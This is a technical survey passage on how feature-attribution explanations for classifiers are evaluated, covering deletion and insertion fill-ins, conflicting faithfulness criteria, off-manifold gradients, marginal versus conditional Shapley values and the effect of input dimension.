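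When patches are blacked out, all the scores in the table fall within 0.012 of each other, and HiResCAM scores worse than a random ranking. With attention masking, the same HiResCAM maps score 0.095 better than random. The black value lay far outside the range of any scan, and Poolpol and colleagues suspect that it disrupted the classifier so badly that the choice of patches hardly mattered. The study is therefore good evidence that how patches are removed determines whether a test can distinguish a method from chance. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout alternate as the top method, but the differences between them are smaller than the margin of error, so the study is weak evidence about which is better. The classifier was right on only 57% of test scans, although a faithful map should describe a poor classifier as accurately as a good one.

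### The fill-in can choose the winner

Some of these rankings of explanation methods depend on how features are deleted, so more data cannot settle them. Take the linear classifier f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ at the point (1, 4), where the output is 7. If deletion sets a feature to zero, deleting x₁ lowers the output by 3 and deleting x₂ lowers it by 4, so x₂ should rank first, as it does under gradient times input. If deletion instead subtracts ½ from a feature, deleting x₁ lowers the output by 1.5 and deleting x₂ lowers it by 0.5, so x₁ should rank first, as it does under the plain gradient.

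Picard and colleagues work this out for linear classifiers in general. With a fill-in of zero, the best possible deletion scores go to gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE. When deletion adds random noise to a feature, only the weights matter, and they conclude that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are best. (Their noise is positive on average, so it raises the score of a feature with a positive weight. Strictly, the gradient's order wins only if one subtracts the noise, and its reverse wins otherwise. Either way the two fill-ins favour different rankings.)

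One study compared more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs and 11 ways of filling in the removed pixels, including zero, the average colour, several kinds of noise and shuffled pixels. The methods' deletion ranking changed markedly with the fill-in, and was equally unstable on a vision transformer. A researcher could therefore look for a fill-in that ranked a preferred method first.

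Insertion rankings looked much steadier for the ResNet50, but for a bad reason. Insertion starts from an image that is entirely fill-in, and Picard and colleagues found that on average 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike the training data, judged by their distance to the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. An attribution therefore scores well if it quickly makes the image resemble the training data, whatever the fill-in. Deletion starts from the intact photograph, and 80% of its score came from images that were still fairly similar to the training data.

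A good fill-in should destroy information and leave the image looking normal, but the standard fill-ins that destroy more information also make the image look less normal. Using a generative model to fill in a realistic background doesn't solve the problem. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow, the model may replace the deleted snow with more snow, and the classifier's score won't fall even though the map was right. Picard and colleagues propose computing a separate fill-in for each network, an image chosen so that the input to the network's last layer is zero. This gave a better trade-off than the standard fill-ins, but evaluation scores computed with it are hard to compare across networks because each network has a different fill-in.

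### Why the criteria conflict

Even with the fill-in fixed, researchers can use the same deletions to check different claims. Three widely used criteria are:

- Infidelity treats the attribution as a forecast. For a random change I to the input, the forecast drop in the score is φ · I and the actual drop is f(x) − f(x − I). Infidelity is the average of the squared difference between them, so lower is better.
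- Sufficiency keeps only the top-ranked features and measures how far the score falls, f(x) − f(top features only). A small fall means that those features are enough to support the prediction, so lower is better.
- Comprehensiveness deletes the top-ranked features and measures how far the score falls, f(x) − f(everything else). A large fall means that the prediction depended on them, so higher is better.

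In November 2026, Shanklin and colleagues proved that each pair of these criteria can rank two explanations of the same prediction in opposite order. The proof is the four-patch classifier above with three attributions. For infidelity, the random change blanks one patch. For the other two criteria, the top-ranked features are the two patches with the highest scores. The deletion and insertion averages in the last two columns follow from the same scores:

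| Attribution | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Deletion (low is good) | Insertion (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 | **6.8** | 8.0 |
| B: 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 | 8.4 | **9.2** |
| C: 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** | 7.8 | 8.6 |

Attribution A gives each patch the exact score drop caused by removing it alone, so its infidelity is zero. But its top pair, patches 1 and 2, contributes little without the others, and the classifier's score is only 1 when it sees just those two. B's top pair, patches 2 and 3, keeps the most of the original score when shown alone. Removing C's top pair, patches 3 and 4, lowers the score the most, although removing either one alone barely changes it. Deletion and insertion therefore rank the three attributions in opposite orders, even though showing the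 classifier another patch never lowers its score. The conflict comes from interactions between patches, which are common in real networks.

Removal tests also conflict on trained networks. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, 2019) compared four methods and an edge detector, which does not use the network, on a small image classifier. When they removed the most relevant pixels first, gradient times input or SHAP did best, depending on what replaced the removed pixels. When they removed the least relevant pixels first, where the prediction should change more slowly if the map is good, the order reversed, and the edge detector and another method with edge-like maps did best. An edge detector gives low scores to large plain areas, and repainting a plain area in the average colour removes little information.

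The scores also varied from image to image. Tomsett and colleagues measured how consistently each test ranked the methods across 10,000 images, on a scale where 1 is perfect consistency and 0 is chance. The best result was 0.48, and researchers often treat anything under 0.65 as unreliable. A method's average score is therefore a poor guide to whether its map for a particular image will be better than another method's. They tested only one network on one dataset, and present their results as an example of what can go wrong, not as a general estimate.

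### Choosing a criterion by its use

Shanklin and colleagues don't think further experiments will reveal a single correct criterion. In their view, all the criteria require an explanation's claim about the model's behaviour to be true, but they differ on what the explanation claims. Highlighting three words could mean "the prediction depends on these words" or "these words are enough for the prediction". Comprehensiveness tests the first claim and sufficiency tests the second. In a review that contains both "superb" and "excellent", highlighting only "superb" can pass the sufficiency test but fail the comprehensiveness test, because "excellent" remains when "superb" is removed. Which claim the explanation should make depends on the reader's purpose.

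US lenders send rejected applicants notices that list reasons for the decision. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone, while a past missed payment adds 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. The Shapley value splits the 4 evenly, giving 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the missed payment and the recent applications. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed reason. If the lender's record of the applicant's credit use was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

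Testing one change at a time doesn't solve the problem either. If two factors can each trigger a penalty alone, this test would blame neither, just as occlusion misses redundant words. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of the notice supports comparing the applicant with someone close to the approval threshold, but doesn't settle how to treat combinations of factors. The intended use can therefore rule out some criteria without selecting one, and the remaining choices need a stated justification. The argument gives even less guidance for a saliency map in a general-purpose software package, where nobody has specified a use.

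### Optimising the curves directly

*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (October 2026) argues that researchers who judge attributions by insertion and deletion curves should compute the attribution that does best on those curves, instead of relying on heuristics that may do well by accident. Its method, Ra-NEM, trains a second network to rank the pixels while the classifier stays fixed. Each training step picks a random number k, keeps the k highest-ranked pixels, and replaces the rest with black, a blurred copy or random noise. It then adjusts the second network to keep the probability of the original class as high as possible. After training, each new explanation takes a single pass through the two networks.

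On 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four classifiers, Ra-NEM averaged 0.494 on insertion minus deletion, compared with 0.422 for RISE, 0.374 for Integrated Gradients and 0.294 for the plain gradient. It was best on three of the classifiers but fifth on VGG16, where RISE scored 0.139 higher. Blanking pixels in Ra-NEM's order of importance changed a ResNet50's prediction after an average of 16.8% of the image, compared with 24.2% for RISE and 31.3% for Integrated Gradients. Ra-NEM's maps changed almost completely when the classifier's weights were randomised, so they don't simply outline objects.

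Ra-NEM also kept its lead over RISE when the fill-in changed. On one classifier, Ra-NEM scored 0.429, 0.466 and 0.261 with noise, black and blur, while RISE scored 0.266, 0.267 and 0.198. However, Ra-NEM's training used the same three fill-ins, which weakens this evidence. A comparison using fill-ins absent from training would be more informative, as would a planted-feature test.

A single ranking can also be the best at every size only if the best set of k features always contains the best set of k − 1. The four-patch classifier breaks this condition for deletion, because removing patch 1 does the most damage of any single patch, but the most damaging pair in the table is 3 and 4. The paper concedes that the condition is unrealistic for many models, but argues that anyone who draws one heat map already assumes it. Ra-NEM still finds a ranking that works well on average over all sizes, which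 is a reasonable goal if you accept the curves as the measure of faithfulness. It can't make the curves a better measure, and its training, like the test, depends on how the classifier reacts to photographs that are mostly blacked out, blurred or replaced with noise.

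## What happens when an explanation depends on inputs unlike real data?

Training adjusts a classifier to answer correctly on realistic inputs. The classifier usually isn't trained on mostly blacked-out photographs or on changes that no real photograph undergoes. Most attributions depend on how it responds to one of these, because perturbation-based methods hide parts of the input and gradients include the classifier's sensitivity to unrealistic changes.

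### Two models that agree on all real data

Suppose an image has two pixels, and in every real image the second is exactly half as bright as the first. The images (2, 1) and (4, 2) can occur, but (2, 0) can't. Take two models:

f(x) = x₁

g(x) = x₁ + k(2x₂ − x₁)

The bracket in g is zero for every real image, so f and g give the same output on all real data, and have the same training and test errors, whatever k is. The gradient of f is (1, 0) and the gradient of g is (1 − k, 2k). With k = 10, both models output 2 for the image (2, 1), but gradient times input gives (2, 0) for f and (−18, 20) for g.

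As with the thermometer classifiers, each attribution is correct for its own model, and no amount of real data can show whether a trained model is closer to f or to g.

Ordinary training doesn't settle the matter either. When gradient descent trains a linear model, every update to the weights is a multiple of a training image, which here means a multiple of (2, 1). The updates never move the weights at right angles to the data, so that part of the weights keeps its random starting value. (Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, would shrink it.)

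The gradient's projection onto the data line doesn't depend on k. This projection is the point closest to the gradient on the line through (0, 0) and (2, 1). It is (0.8, 0.4) for both f, whose gradient is (1, 0), and g, whose gradient is (−9, 20). It measures how the output changes from one real image to another, which is the same for both models.

### Most of a gradient map is free to vary

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) proved a general version of this result in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*. Suppose the data lie on a smooth m-dimensional manifold in a space of d input values. For any classifier with bounded derivatives and any target map, there is another classifier that gives exactly the same output everywhere on the manifold, and whose gradient map differs from the target by a mean squared error of at most m/d when both maps are scaled so that every score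 lies between −0.5 and 0.5. For the artificial digits of Bordt and colleagues, which have ten manifold dimensions and 1,024 pixels, the bound is below 0.01. The theorem also covers gradient times input and one version of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation.

The proof generalises the construction of g. Near any real image, one can choose coordinates so that the first m run along the manifold and the other d − m are zero everywhere on it, as 2x₂ − x₁ is in the two-pixel example. Each of these d − m coordinates is multiplied by the slope needed to match the target map and added to the classifier, just as g adds k(2x₂ − x₁). The additions are zero on the manifold, so the outputs there don't change, but the gradient in those d − m directions now matches the target exactly. A curved manifold needs many overlapping patches of coordinates, which a smooth weighted average joins while preserving both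 properties. The new gradient can then differ from the target only in the m directions along the manifold. Each of these adds at most 1 to the sum of squared differences, so dividing by d gives a mean squared difference of at most m/d.

The theorem shows that such classifiers exist, but not that training produces them. It also covers less than "any target" suggests. No choice of k gives g the gradient (−0.8, −0.4), because the output would then have to fall as real images get brighter. For the same reason, a target map that lies mostly in the tangent space can't be matched. The mean squared error for such a target can be below m/d even when the error is as large as the target.

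People can also exploit this freedom deliberately, by building models whose LIME, SHAP or gradient explanations mislead an auditor while their predictions hardly change.

### Projecting the gradient onto the tangent space

Anders and colleagues propose keeping only the part of the gradient that is tangent to the data manifold. Two classifiers that agree on the manifold, such as f and g, then get the same explanation.

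The tangent space is hard to find. For small greyscale pictures of digits and clothing, Anders and colleagues fitted a flat 30-dimensional surface to an image's nearest neighbours in the training set. This failed on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, because an image's nearest neighbours there were different pictures rather than slight variations of it. So they trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short code and then reconstruct it, and estimated the tangent space from the directions in which the reconstruction moves when the code changes. This took about 48 hours on four GPUs, and they say that doing the same for ImageNet photographs is challenging and takes a lot of computing.

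With Integrated Gradients, the gradient at each point on the path should strictly have its own projection, but points on the path can lie off the manifold, where no tangent space exists. Anders and colleagues make a further compromise and use the tangent space at the photograph for the whole path.

The projected maps were considerably less noisy than the originals, and much harder to manipulate. But projection discards information about the classifier. The model f ignores the second pixel, yet its projected gradient gives that pixel a score of 0.4. An engineer who saw only the projected gradients could not tell f from g, even though g is fragile in the same way as thermometer classifier C and f is not. The projection is the right explanation for someone who wants to know how the output varies among real images, but not for someone who wants to know which pixels the model uses or what could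 make it fail.

### Do better explanations lie closer to the manifold?

Bordt and colleagues introduced a measure of the fraction of an attribution that lies in the tangent space. They used it to test what they call the manifold hypothesis, that gradient-based attributions are more structured and explanatory the more closely they align with the tangent space.

Even a random vector lies partly in the tangent space. For a manifold of dimension m in a d-dimensional input space, the expected fraction is about √(m/d), or 0.1 for the artificial digits. On those digits, the average fraction was 0.31 for the plain gradient and 0.40 for gradient times input. Across six image datasets, the fraction was always higher for the plain gradient than for a random vector, and higher still for Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and gradient times input. It was highest for gradient times input on the artificial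 digits and CIFAR-10, and for SmoothGrad on handwritten characters, chest X-rays and eye scans. Some of the gain from gradient times input may come from the image it multiplies by rather than from the network.

Bordt and colleagues then asked people to compare maps without telling them what the maps were. For CIFAR-10 photographs, participants judged that gradient times input highlighted the object better than the plain gradient in 217 of 300 comparisons, and preferred the gradient in 36. The average tangent fraction was 0.43 for gradient times input and 0.27 for the plain gradient, which is only slightly better than the roughly 0.22 expected of a random vector. When participants saw one attribution split into its tangent part and the remainder, they called the tangent part more structured in 580 of 600 cases and never chose the remainder.

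These are judgements of plausibility, and Bordt and colleagues regard alignment as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation. A random direction within the tangent space also looks structured, but it has nothing to do with the classifier and would fail the randomised-weights test. They also found that ranking pixels by how much each lies in the tangent space, without using the classifier, beat every explanation method in a remove-and-retrain test on the digits. That ranking would fail whenever an image contains an extra object that is irrelevant to the label.

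High accuracy alone doesn't produce alignment. Bordt and colleagues constructed a classification problem where a network with no test errors has a gradient inside the tangent space for about half the data and perpendicular to it for the other half. On the digits, the tangent fraction started at chance, rose quickly early in training, then fell as the network fitted the labels more closely. Adversarial training, which trains the network on deliberately altered images, prevented this fall and raised the fraction to 0.68.

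The evidence is also limited because Bordt and colleagues trained and explained their classifiers on images that an autoencoder had generated or reconstructed, so they measured the tangent space of those images. For CIFAR-10, the autoencoder's code had 144 numbers, and a longer code would have given a larger tangent space.

They also argue that the part of an attribution outside the tangent space is not an explanation, even if the network responds to it strongly. This is reasonable as a claim about what people can make sense of, but it is hard to accept as a claim about faithfulness, because g does respond strongly to changes outside the tangent space.

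### LIME can fit the wrong region

*A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability* (Li, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which unrealistic inputs make a LIME-style explanation wrong. Suppose the model is x₁ − βx₁x₂², and x₂ is zero in all real data. On real data the model reduces to x₁, so the correct slope for x₁ is 1. The explanation method samples random points around (0, 0), spread equally in both directions, and fits a linear function to the model's outputs, as LIME does for tabular data. If x₂² averages 1 over these points, the fitted slope for x₁ is 1 − β. With β = 10 the slope is −9, and sampling more points the same way would not correct it.

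Li and colleagues suggest fitting the line to real examples near the input, which gives a slope of 1. But if a third input always equals the first, then x₁, x₃ and −x₁ + 2x₃ all fit the real data perfectly, so the fit can't show which input the model uses. And where real examples are scarce, as with a rare disease, the line mostly describes how the model treats more common cases.

*DECAF* (You, 2026) measures how much the method of hiding pixels in an image affects a network's response. It takes pairs of ImageNet photographs that show the same object against different backgrounds, gradually reveals both from an uninformative starting image, and records the difference between their scores along the way. Changing only how the pictures were revealed raised the total response by nearly 80%. Responses that agreed with the difference between the finished pictures hardly changed. The increase came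 mainly from pairs whose finished pictures scored almost the same, where the response more than quadrupled. Unrealistic half-revealed images are a plausible cause, but according to the paper, the measure can't distinguish them from other causes, such as uncertainty near a decision boundary.

### Marginal and conditional Shapley values

Computing a Shapley value requires a score v(S) for every set S of visible features, which means filling in the hidden ones. There are two standard ways to do this.

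- Marginal: draw the hidden values from the data without regard to the visible ones, and average the outputs. In symbols, v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)], where x_S are the visible values and X_rest the random ones.
- Conditional: draw the hidden values only from data that match the visible ones. In symbols, v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

(Some papers call the marginal version "interventional" or "off-manifold" and the conditional version "observational" or "on-manifold".)

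In the two-pixel example, suppose half of all real images are (0, 0) and half are (2, 1). The average output is 1, so the explanation of (2, 1) has to divide up a difference of 2 − 1 = 1. For f, showing only the second pixel gives a marginal score of 1, because the first pixel is 0 or 2 with equal probability. The conditional score is 2, because a second pixel of 1 means that the first must be 2. Working through both orders gives these values:

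| Model | Marginal Shapley values | Conditional Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| f | (1, 0) | (½, ½) |
| g with k = 10 | (−9, 10) | (½, ½) |

The marginal values differ between f and g, but only because computing them involves running g on (2, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur. The conditional values use only real images, so they are the same for both models, and they give half the credit to a pixel that f ignores.

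### Which version is right?

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) defends marginal values, using almost the same example as f. It treats the classifier's inputs as causes of its output. To measure an input's effect, one sets that input directly, which does not change the others. The other inputs should therefore come from their usual distribution, whatever value was set. On this view, the marginal filling that SHAP uses in practice is the correct definition, not just an approximation, and attempts to improve it make it worse.

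The conditional version of the Shapley value gives the second pixel ½, even though f doesn't use it, because the conditional score v(S) depends on whether that pixel is visible. This is consistent with the guarantee that a player who contributes nothing gets nothing, because the guarantee applies to the scores v(S) rather than directly to f.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) defend conditional values in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, arguing that marginal values test the classifier on inputs unlike its training data. They call the result "garbage-in-garbage-out". To show the problem, they built datasets of 10,000 points with 20 features. In 99% of the points, every feature was a noisy copy of one hidden number, either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features were noisy copies of the opposite number. They trained a detector that found the outliers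 with perfect accuracy, and counted an explanation as wrong unless the first five features had the five highest scores. Marginal values were wrong for a quarter of the outliers when noise was low and for two-thirds when it was highest. Conditional values were wrong far less often.

The errors arise because marginal filling combines readings near 0 from one point with readings near 1 from another, which creates new outliers. The marginal values were therefore a poor guide to what made the point unusual, though they may still have accurately described the detector, which does react to such mixtures.

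Another of their results gives weaker support for using conditional values to explain a model. They proved that as a classifier approaches the best possible one, its conditional score v(S) approaches the true probability of the label given the visible features. They confirmed this on survey data about drug use, where conditional values for a single classifier closely matched the accuracy gained by adding each feature and retraining, which took 1,024 separate models. But this means that two best possible classifiers that use different features get the same explanation, which describes the data rather than either classifier. The remove-and-retrain test has the same weakness.

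Whether that is a fault can depend on why someone wants the explanation. Frye and colleagues trained two networks to predict income from census records, and the two gave the same prediction for 98.5% of people. The marginal Shapley value for sex was zero in one network. The conditional values were similar for both, because other features reveal a person's sex. An auditor looking for discrimination through such proxies would learn more from the conditional values.

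Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice between marginal and conditional values a catch-22. Marginal values depend on how the model behaves on inputs unlike its training data, and conditional values depend on which features the analyst lists. In the two-pixel example, add a third pixel that always equals the second and that f also ignores. Any one visible pixel now reveals the whole image, so each gets ⅓, and the score of the only pixel that f uses falls from ½ to ⅓. With 100 identical pixels, it would be 0.01. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated, so conditional values can spread credit far beyond the pixels that a network responds to. One proposed remedy counts only the orders in which causes come before their effects, but the analyst must know the causes, and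 Kumar and colleagues show that the scores then depend on how much the analyst knows.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that marginal and conditional Shapley values are each right for some uses. In their "true to the model" example, they trained a linear model on loan records to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and reset up to ten of them to the average. Resetting features in the marginal order lowered the predicted risk much more than resetting them in the conditional order. This result was guaranteed, so the experiment illustrates the argument but doesn't test it. In a linear model, a feature's marginal value is its weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much resetting the feature lowers the model's output.

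"True to the Model or True to the Data?" uses the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depends on 40 of them. A Lasso model was fitted to this data. Lasso tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Ranking genes by conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal ones, because conditional values also give credit to the genes Lasso ignored. However, marginal values did about as well with a different regression method that spreads its weights over correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

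If the goal is faithfulness to the model, marginal values are the better choice. A bank would be giving an applicant a false reason if it cited a feature that its model never read. Chen and colleagues also favor marginal values for loans and for most other uses of explanations. But marginal values include the model's outputs on impossible inputs, and with photographs nearly every input they use is impossible. Sarpong and Commey (2026) still treat the choice as one that each study has to make and report.

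### What a generative model adds, and what it leaks

Conditional values for a photograph can't be computed by counting matching examples, since no two photographs share the same visible pixels. Frye and colleagues tried two substitutes. The first is a generative model that learns to sample plausible values for the hidden features given the visible ones, and it can be used for many classifiers trained on the same data. The second is a surrogate network that learns to predict the classifier's output directly from a partly hidden input, and it must be retrained for each classifier.

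They compared the average squared difference between the classifier's output on the full input and the estimate from the visible part (lower is better):

| Data | Marginal filling | Generative model | Surrogate network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.063 | 0.054 | 0.044 |
| Age of abalone (a shellfish) | 0.065 | 0.029 | 0.020 |
| Census income | 0.034 | 0.030 | 0.025 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.045 | 0.026 | 0.012 |

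The surrogate was best throughout, and on the drug data it came close to the lowest possible error. It also varied less when retrained and needed about a tenth as many runs of the model. On the digits, the marginal maps were faint and scattered because the classifier made sensible predictions only when nearly all the pixels were visible, while the conditional maps showed the pen strokes clearly. The error measure is lowest for the exact conditional value, so these figures show how well each method approximates conditional values, but not whether conditional values are the right goal.

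Realistic filling can restore the information that occlusion was meant to remove, and better generative models can't prevent this. For example, a model may replace the snow deleted from behind a husky with more snow. If occlusion hides the first pixel of (2, 1), a perfect generative model restores it from the second, so occlusion gives a score of zero to the only pixel that f uses.

The same leak can inflate a score. If only a husky's ear is visible, a good generative model may draw the rest of the husky, and the classifier will recognise it. The ear then gets a high score because of what the generative model has learned about dogs. A fill-in that leaks nothing would have to ignore the visible pixels, as marginal filling does, and marginal filling produces impossible images.

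Chen and colleagues suggest avoiding the problem by describing the input with independent factors, for which the marginal and conditional values are equal. The two-pixel images have a single factor, their overall brightness, which would receive the full credit of 1 for both f and g. This attribution is correct for both models on every real image, but it doesn't show which pixel each model uses, which an engineer would need to know if one of the camera's pixels failed.

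## Why does the number of input features matter?

The two-pixel model g gives absurd attributions only when k is large. Trained networks can end up with similarly large off-manifold weights, partly because an image has thousands of directions in which no training example varies, and the random weights left in those directions add up.

### Weights that training never moves

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, calculate the size of this leftover for a simple network with m neurons and one output:

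f(x) = Σᵢ uᵢ · max(0, wᵢ · x)

Each neuron has d weights, wᵢ, and is active on an input if wᵢ · x is positive. These weights start as random draws from a normal distribution with variance 1/d, a standard choice. Each output weight uᵢ is fixed at 1/√m or −1/√m. The training inputs all lie in a linear subspace (a flat surface through the origin) of dimension d − ℓ, which leaves ℓ directions unused. The argument has four steps:

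1. As in the linear model trained on two-pixel images, gradient descent only adds multiples of training inputs to wᵢ, so the part of wᵢ in the unused directions keeps its random starting value.
2. At a realistic input, the gradient of f is the sum of uᵢwᵢ over the k active neurons. Its part in the unused directions is therefore a sum of k random leftovers, each multiplied by ±1/√m.
3. A realistic input has no component in the unused directions either, so the leftovers don't affect which neurons are active. They are still independent random draws, and their squared lengths add up on average. Each has an average squared length of ℓ/d, so the whole sum has an average squared length of kℓ/(md).
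4. A random sum like this is rarely much shorter than average. With probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16), its length is at least √(kℓ/(2md)).

CIFAR-10 photographs have d = 3,072 input features. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a dataset varies most, shows that 216 directions account for 95% of their variance. If the photographs lay exactly in those 216 dimensions and half the neurons were active, ℓ would be 3,072 − 216 = 2,856 and the bound would be √(½ × 2,856 / (2 × 3,072)), or about 0.48.

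The slope is much gentler along the data. Melamed and Caruana (2023), in *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers*, estimate it from the distance between inputs. Two inputs are typically about √d apart and their outputs differ by an amount of order 1, so the average slope between them is about 1/√d, or 0.02 for CIFAR-10. The network would be more than twenty times as steep in directions in which photographs do not vary.

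The leftover weights do not affect the output for a real photograph, so their contributions to gradient times input sum to zero over all the pixels. They still change individual pixels' scores, as with thermometer classifier C.

The 0.02 figure is only a rough average slope between two inputs, and the gradient can be steeper in other directions along the data. If 0.02 were the whole on-manifold part, only about 4% of the gradient's length would lie in the tangent space. Bordt and colleagues measured 27% for CIFAR-10. They used different networks and images, but their result suggests that the true contrast is less extreme.

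### How far the result extends

The theorem covers a two-layer network in which only the first layer trains, with plain gradient descent, no weight decay and perfectly flat data. Step 1 holds more widely, for any network whose first layer connects every input to every neuron, but it fails for optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each weight's update separately. It may also fail for convolutional networks, because a 3 × 3 filter on a colour photograph receives only 27 numbers, and there may be no unused direction among them. Melamed and colleagues leave convolutional networks and curved manifolds to future work.

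Real photographs also vary a little in the other 2,856 directions, so training moves those weights somewhat. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparability* (2024) therefore defines off-manifold directions as those in which the data vary little. It links a network's vulnerability to ill-conditioning, where training makes slow progress in some directions because the data barely vary there.

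Melamed and colleagues prove that two changes to training shrink the leftover weights:

- Smaller initial weights. If the starting weights for CIFAR-10 are about 78 times smaller than usual, the off-subspace gradient is at most 1/√d, the same order as the slope along the data.
- Weight decay, which multiplies every weight by slightly less than 1 at each step. With a step size of 0.1 and a decay of 0.0005, which are common settings, it takes about 87,000 steps to guarantee the same limit. That is more than 200 passes through CIFAR-10 in batches of 128.

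In a three-layer network trained on handwritten digits projected onto a 32-dimensional subspace, smaller initial weights increased the change needed off the subspace to flip an answer. The change needed within the subspace stayed almost the same. A five-layer network trained on seven points along a line behaved similarly.

*Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (Belrose and Scherlis, 2024) measures how the final weights of a small digit classifier depend on its initial weights. In about 3,000 of the 4,810 directions in weight space, a change to the initial weights led to an almost identical change in the final weights. These changes had virtually no effect on predictions for test digits, but they affected predictions for images of random noise about as much as changes in any other direction did. When Belrose and Scherlis trained on noise instead of digits, nearly all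 of these directions disappeared, so they come from the structure of the data. The classifier had only one hidden layer, and nobody knows how many such directions remain in a large modern network.

Weight decay also has drawbacks. In *Solving Inverse Problems with Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025), stronger decay removed the off-subspace error faster but left a larger error on the task itself. In *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), stronger decay made vision transformers represent CIFAR-10 images in fewer internal dimensions. The paper argues that features that share dimensions interfere with each other and that an attacker can exploit this interference.

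### Retraining gives a different map

Since the leftover weights come from the random start, two networks trained on the same data from different starts should have unrelated leftovers. Melamed and Caruana derive this as a corollary. The cosine similarity of the two off-subspace gradients, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, is at most of order 1/√ℓ. For CIFAR-10, this is about 0.02. (The printed proof divides by m² where it should divide by m, so the stated probability is too high. The order of magnitude is still right, because it is the typical cosine of two random directions in ℓ dimensions.)

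Suppose two networks' gradients agree perfectly within the data subspace, which contains a fraction t of each gradient's length, and are unrelated outside it. The cosine between the full gradients is then about t², or 0.07 with Bordt and colleagues' value of 0.27 for t. Two networks could therefore classify every photograph identically and have almost unrelated gradient maps.

As with f and g, each map can be correct for its own network, so a map that changes after retraining doesn't prove that the explanation method is unstable. But a single gradient map may mostly reflect the network's random initialization rather than what it learned from the data. Averaging the gradients of n retrained networks keeps what they share and shrinks what is specific to each by a factor of √n, although the average describes the group and not the network in use. Melamed and Caruana use agreement between retrained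 networks to choose which words to highlight in a text.

Tests on trained networks partly support this. In *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), retraining a recurrent network on data from online courses with a new random seed changed the feature scores much more than rerunning the explanation method did. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) compared two ResNet50 networks trained on separate halves of a million ImageNet photographs, and found that smoothing made their gradient and Integrated Gradients maps more alike.

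Coarser methods give more consistent results when a network is retrained. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) studied networks that predict how authentic people would judge an image to be. Across ten retrained copies of each network, LIME maps had an average correlation of about 0.85, and Grad-CAM maps were also consistent for most architectures. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) acknowledges that individual maps vary with the training seed, but reports that correlations between models' attributions, computed over regions of the image, stayed stable. These results are compatible with the corollary, which is about raw gradients, because scores for whole regions average out much of the fine detail in which the networks differ.

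### The gap between data and input dimension

In *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) object that the leftovers become negligible if training runs to convergence. With the usual loss functions, the weights keep growing and eventually point in a direction determined entirely by the training data. The leftovers stay the same size, so their share of the weights shrinks towards zero. Melamed and colleagues had noted, however, that training effectively stops long before this point because the loss becomes too flat to move the weights. Haldar and colleagues accept that the starting weights matter in practice, but don't think they are the main cause of off-manifold vulnerability.

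Haldar and colleagues model the data as clusters, each shifted by a small random amount in the otherwise unused directions, much as a camera might add the same faint pattern to every photograph it takes. The network learns these shifts because they help to predict the label. Haldar and colleagues prove that as the dimension gap (the input dimension minus the dimension of the data) grows, the off-manifold change needed to flip an answer shrinks towards zero, measured by the largest change to any one input value.

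If the off-manifold gradient comes from the network's random initialization, it should differ between retrained networks and carry no information about the data. If it comes from faint patterns in the training set, it should be largely the same across retrained networks, and an attribution that includes it describes something the network learned. Both sources could contribute to the gradient in the same network.

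Haldar and colleagues tested the effect of the gap between the input dimension and the data's own dimension by training ResNet-18 networks to tell dogs from churches at three resolutions. The input dimension rose from 12,288 to 307,200, while estimates of the data's own dimension hardly changed (for example, from 29 to 31 by one method). All the networks reached about 99% accuracy, but at higher resolutions, small changes to an image more easily caused them to misclassify it. Adding a plain grey border to digit images had a similar effect, although the border contains no information.

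In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) reach a related result without any assumption about the data. For a broad class of ReLU networks with standard random weights, each of the logit's d derivatives has a typical size proportional to 1/√d. The length of the gradient (the square root of the sum of squares) therefore doesn't depend on d, but the sum of the absolute derivatives grows as √d. Compared with a CIFAR-10 image, a 224 × 224 photograph has pixel scores about seven times smaller and a total absolute score about seven times larger. If someone nudges every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the logit, the small effects add up, whereas the effects of random nudges mostly cancel.

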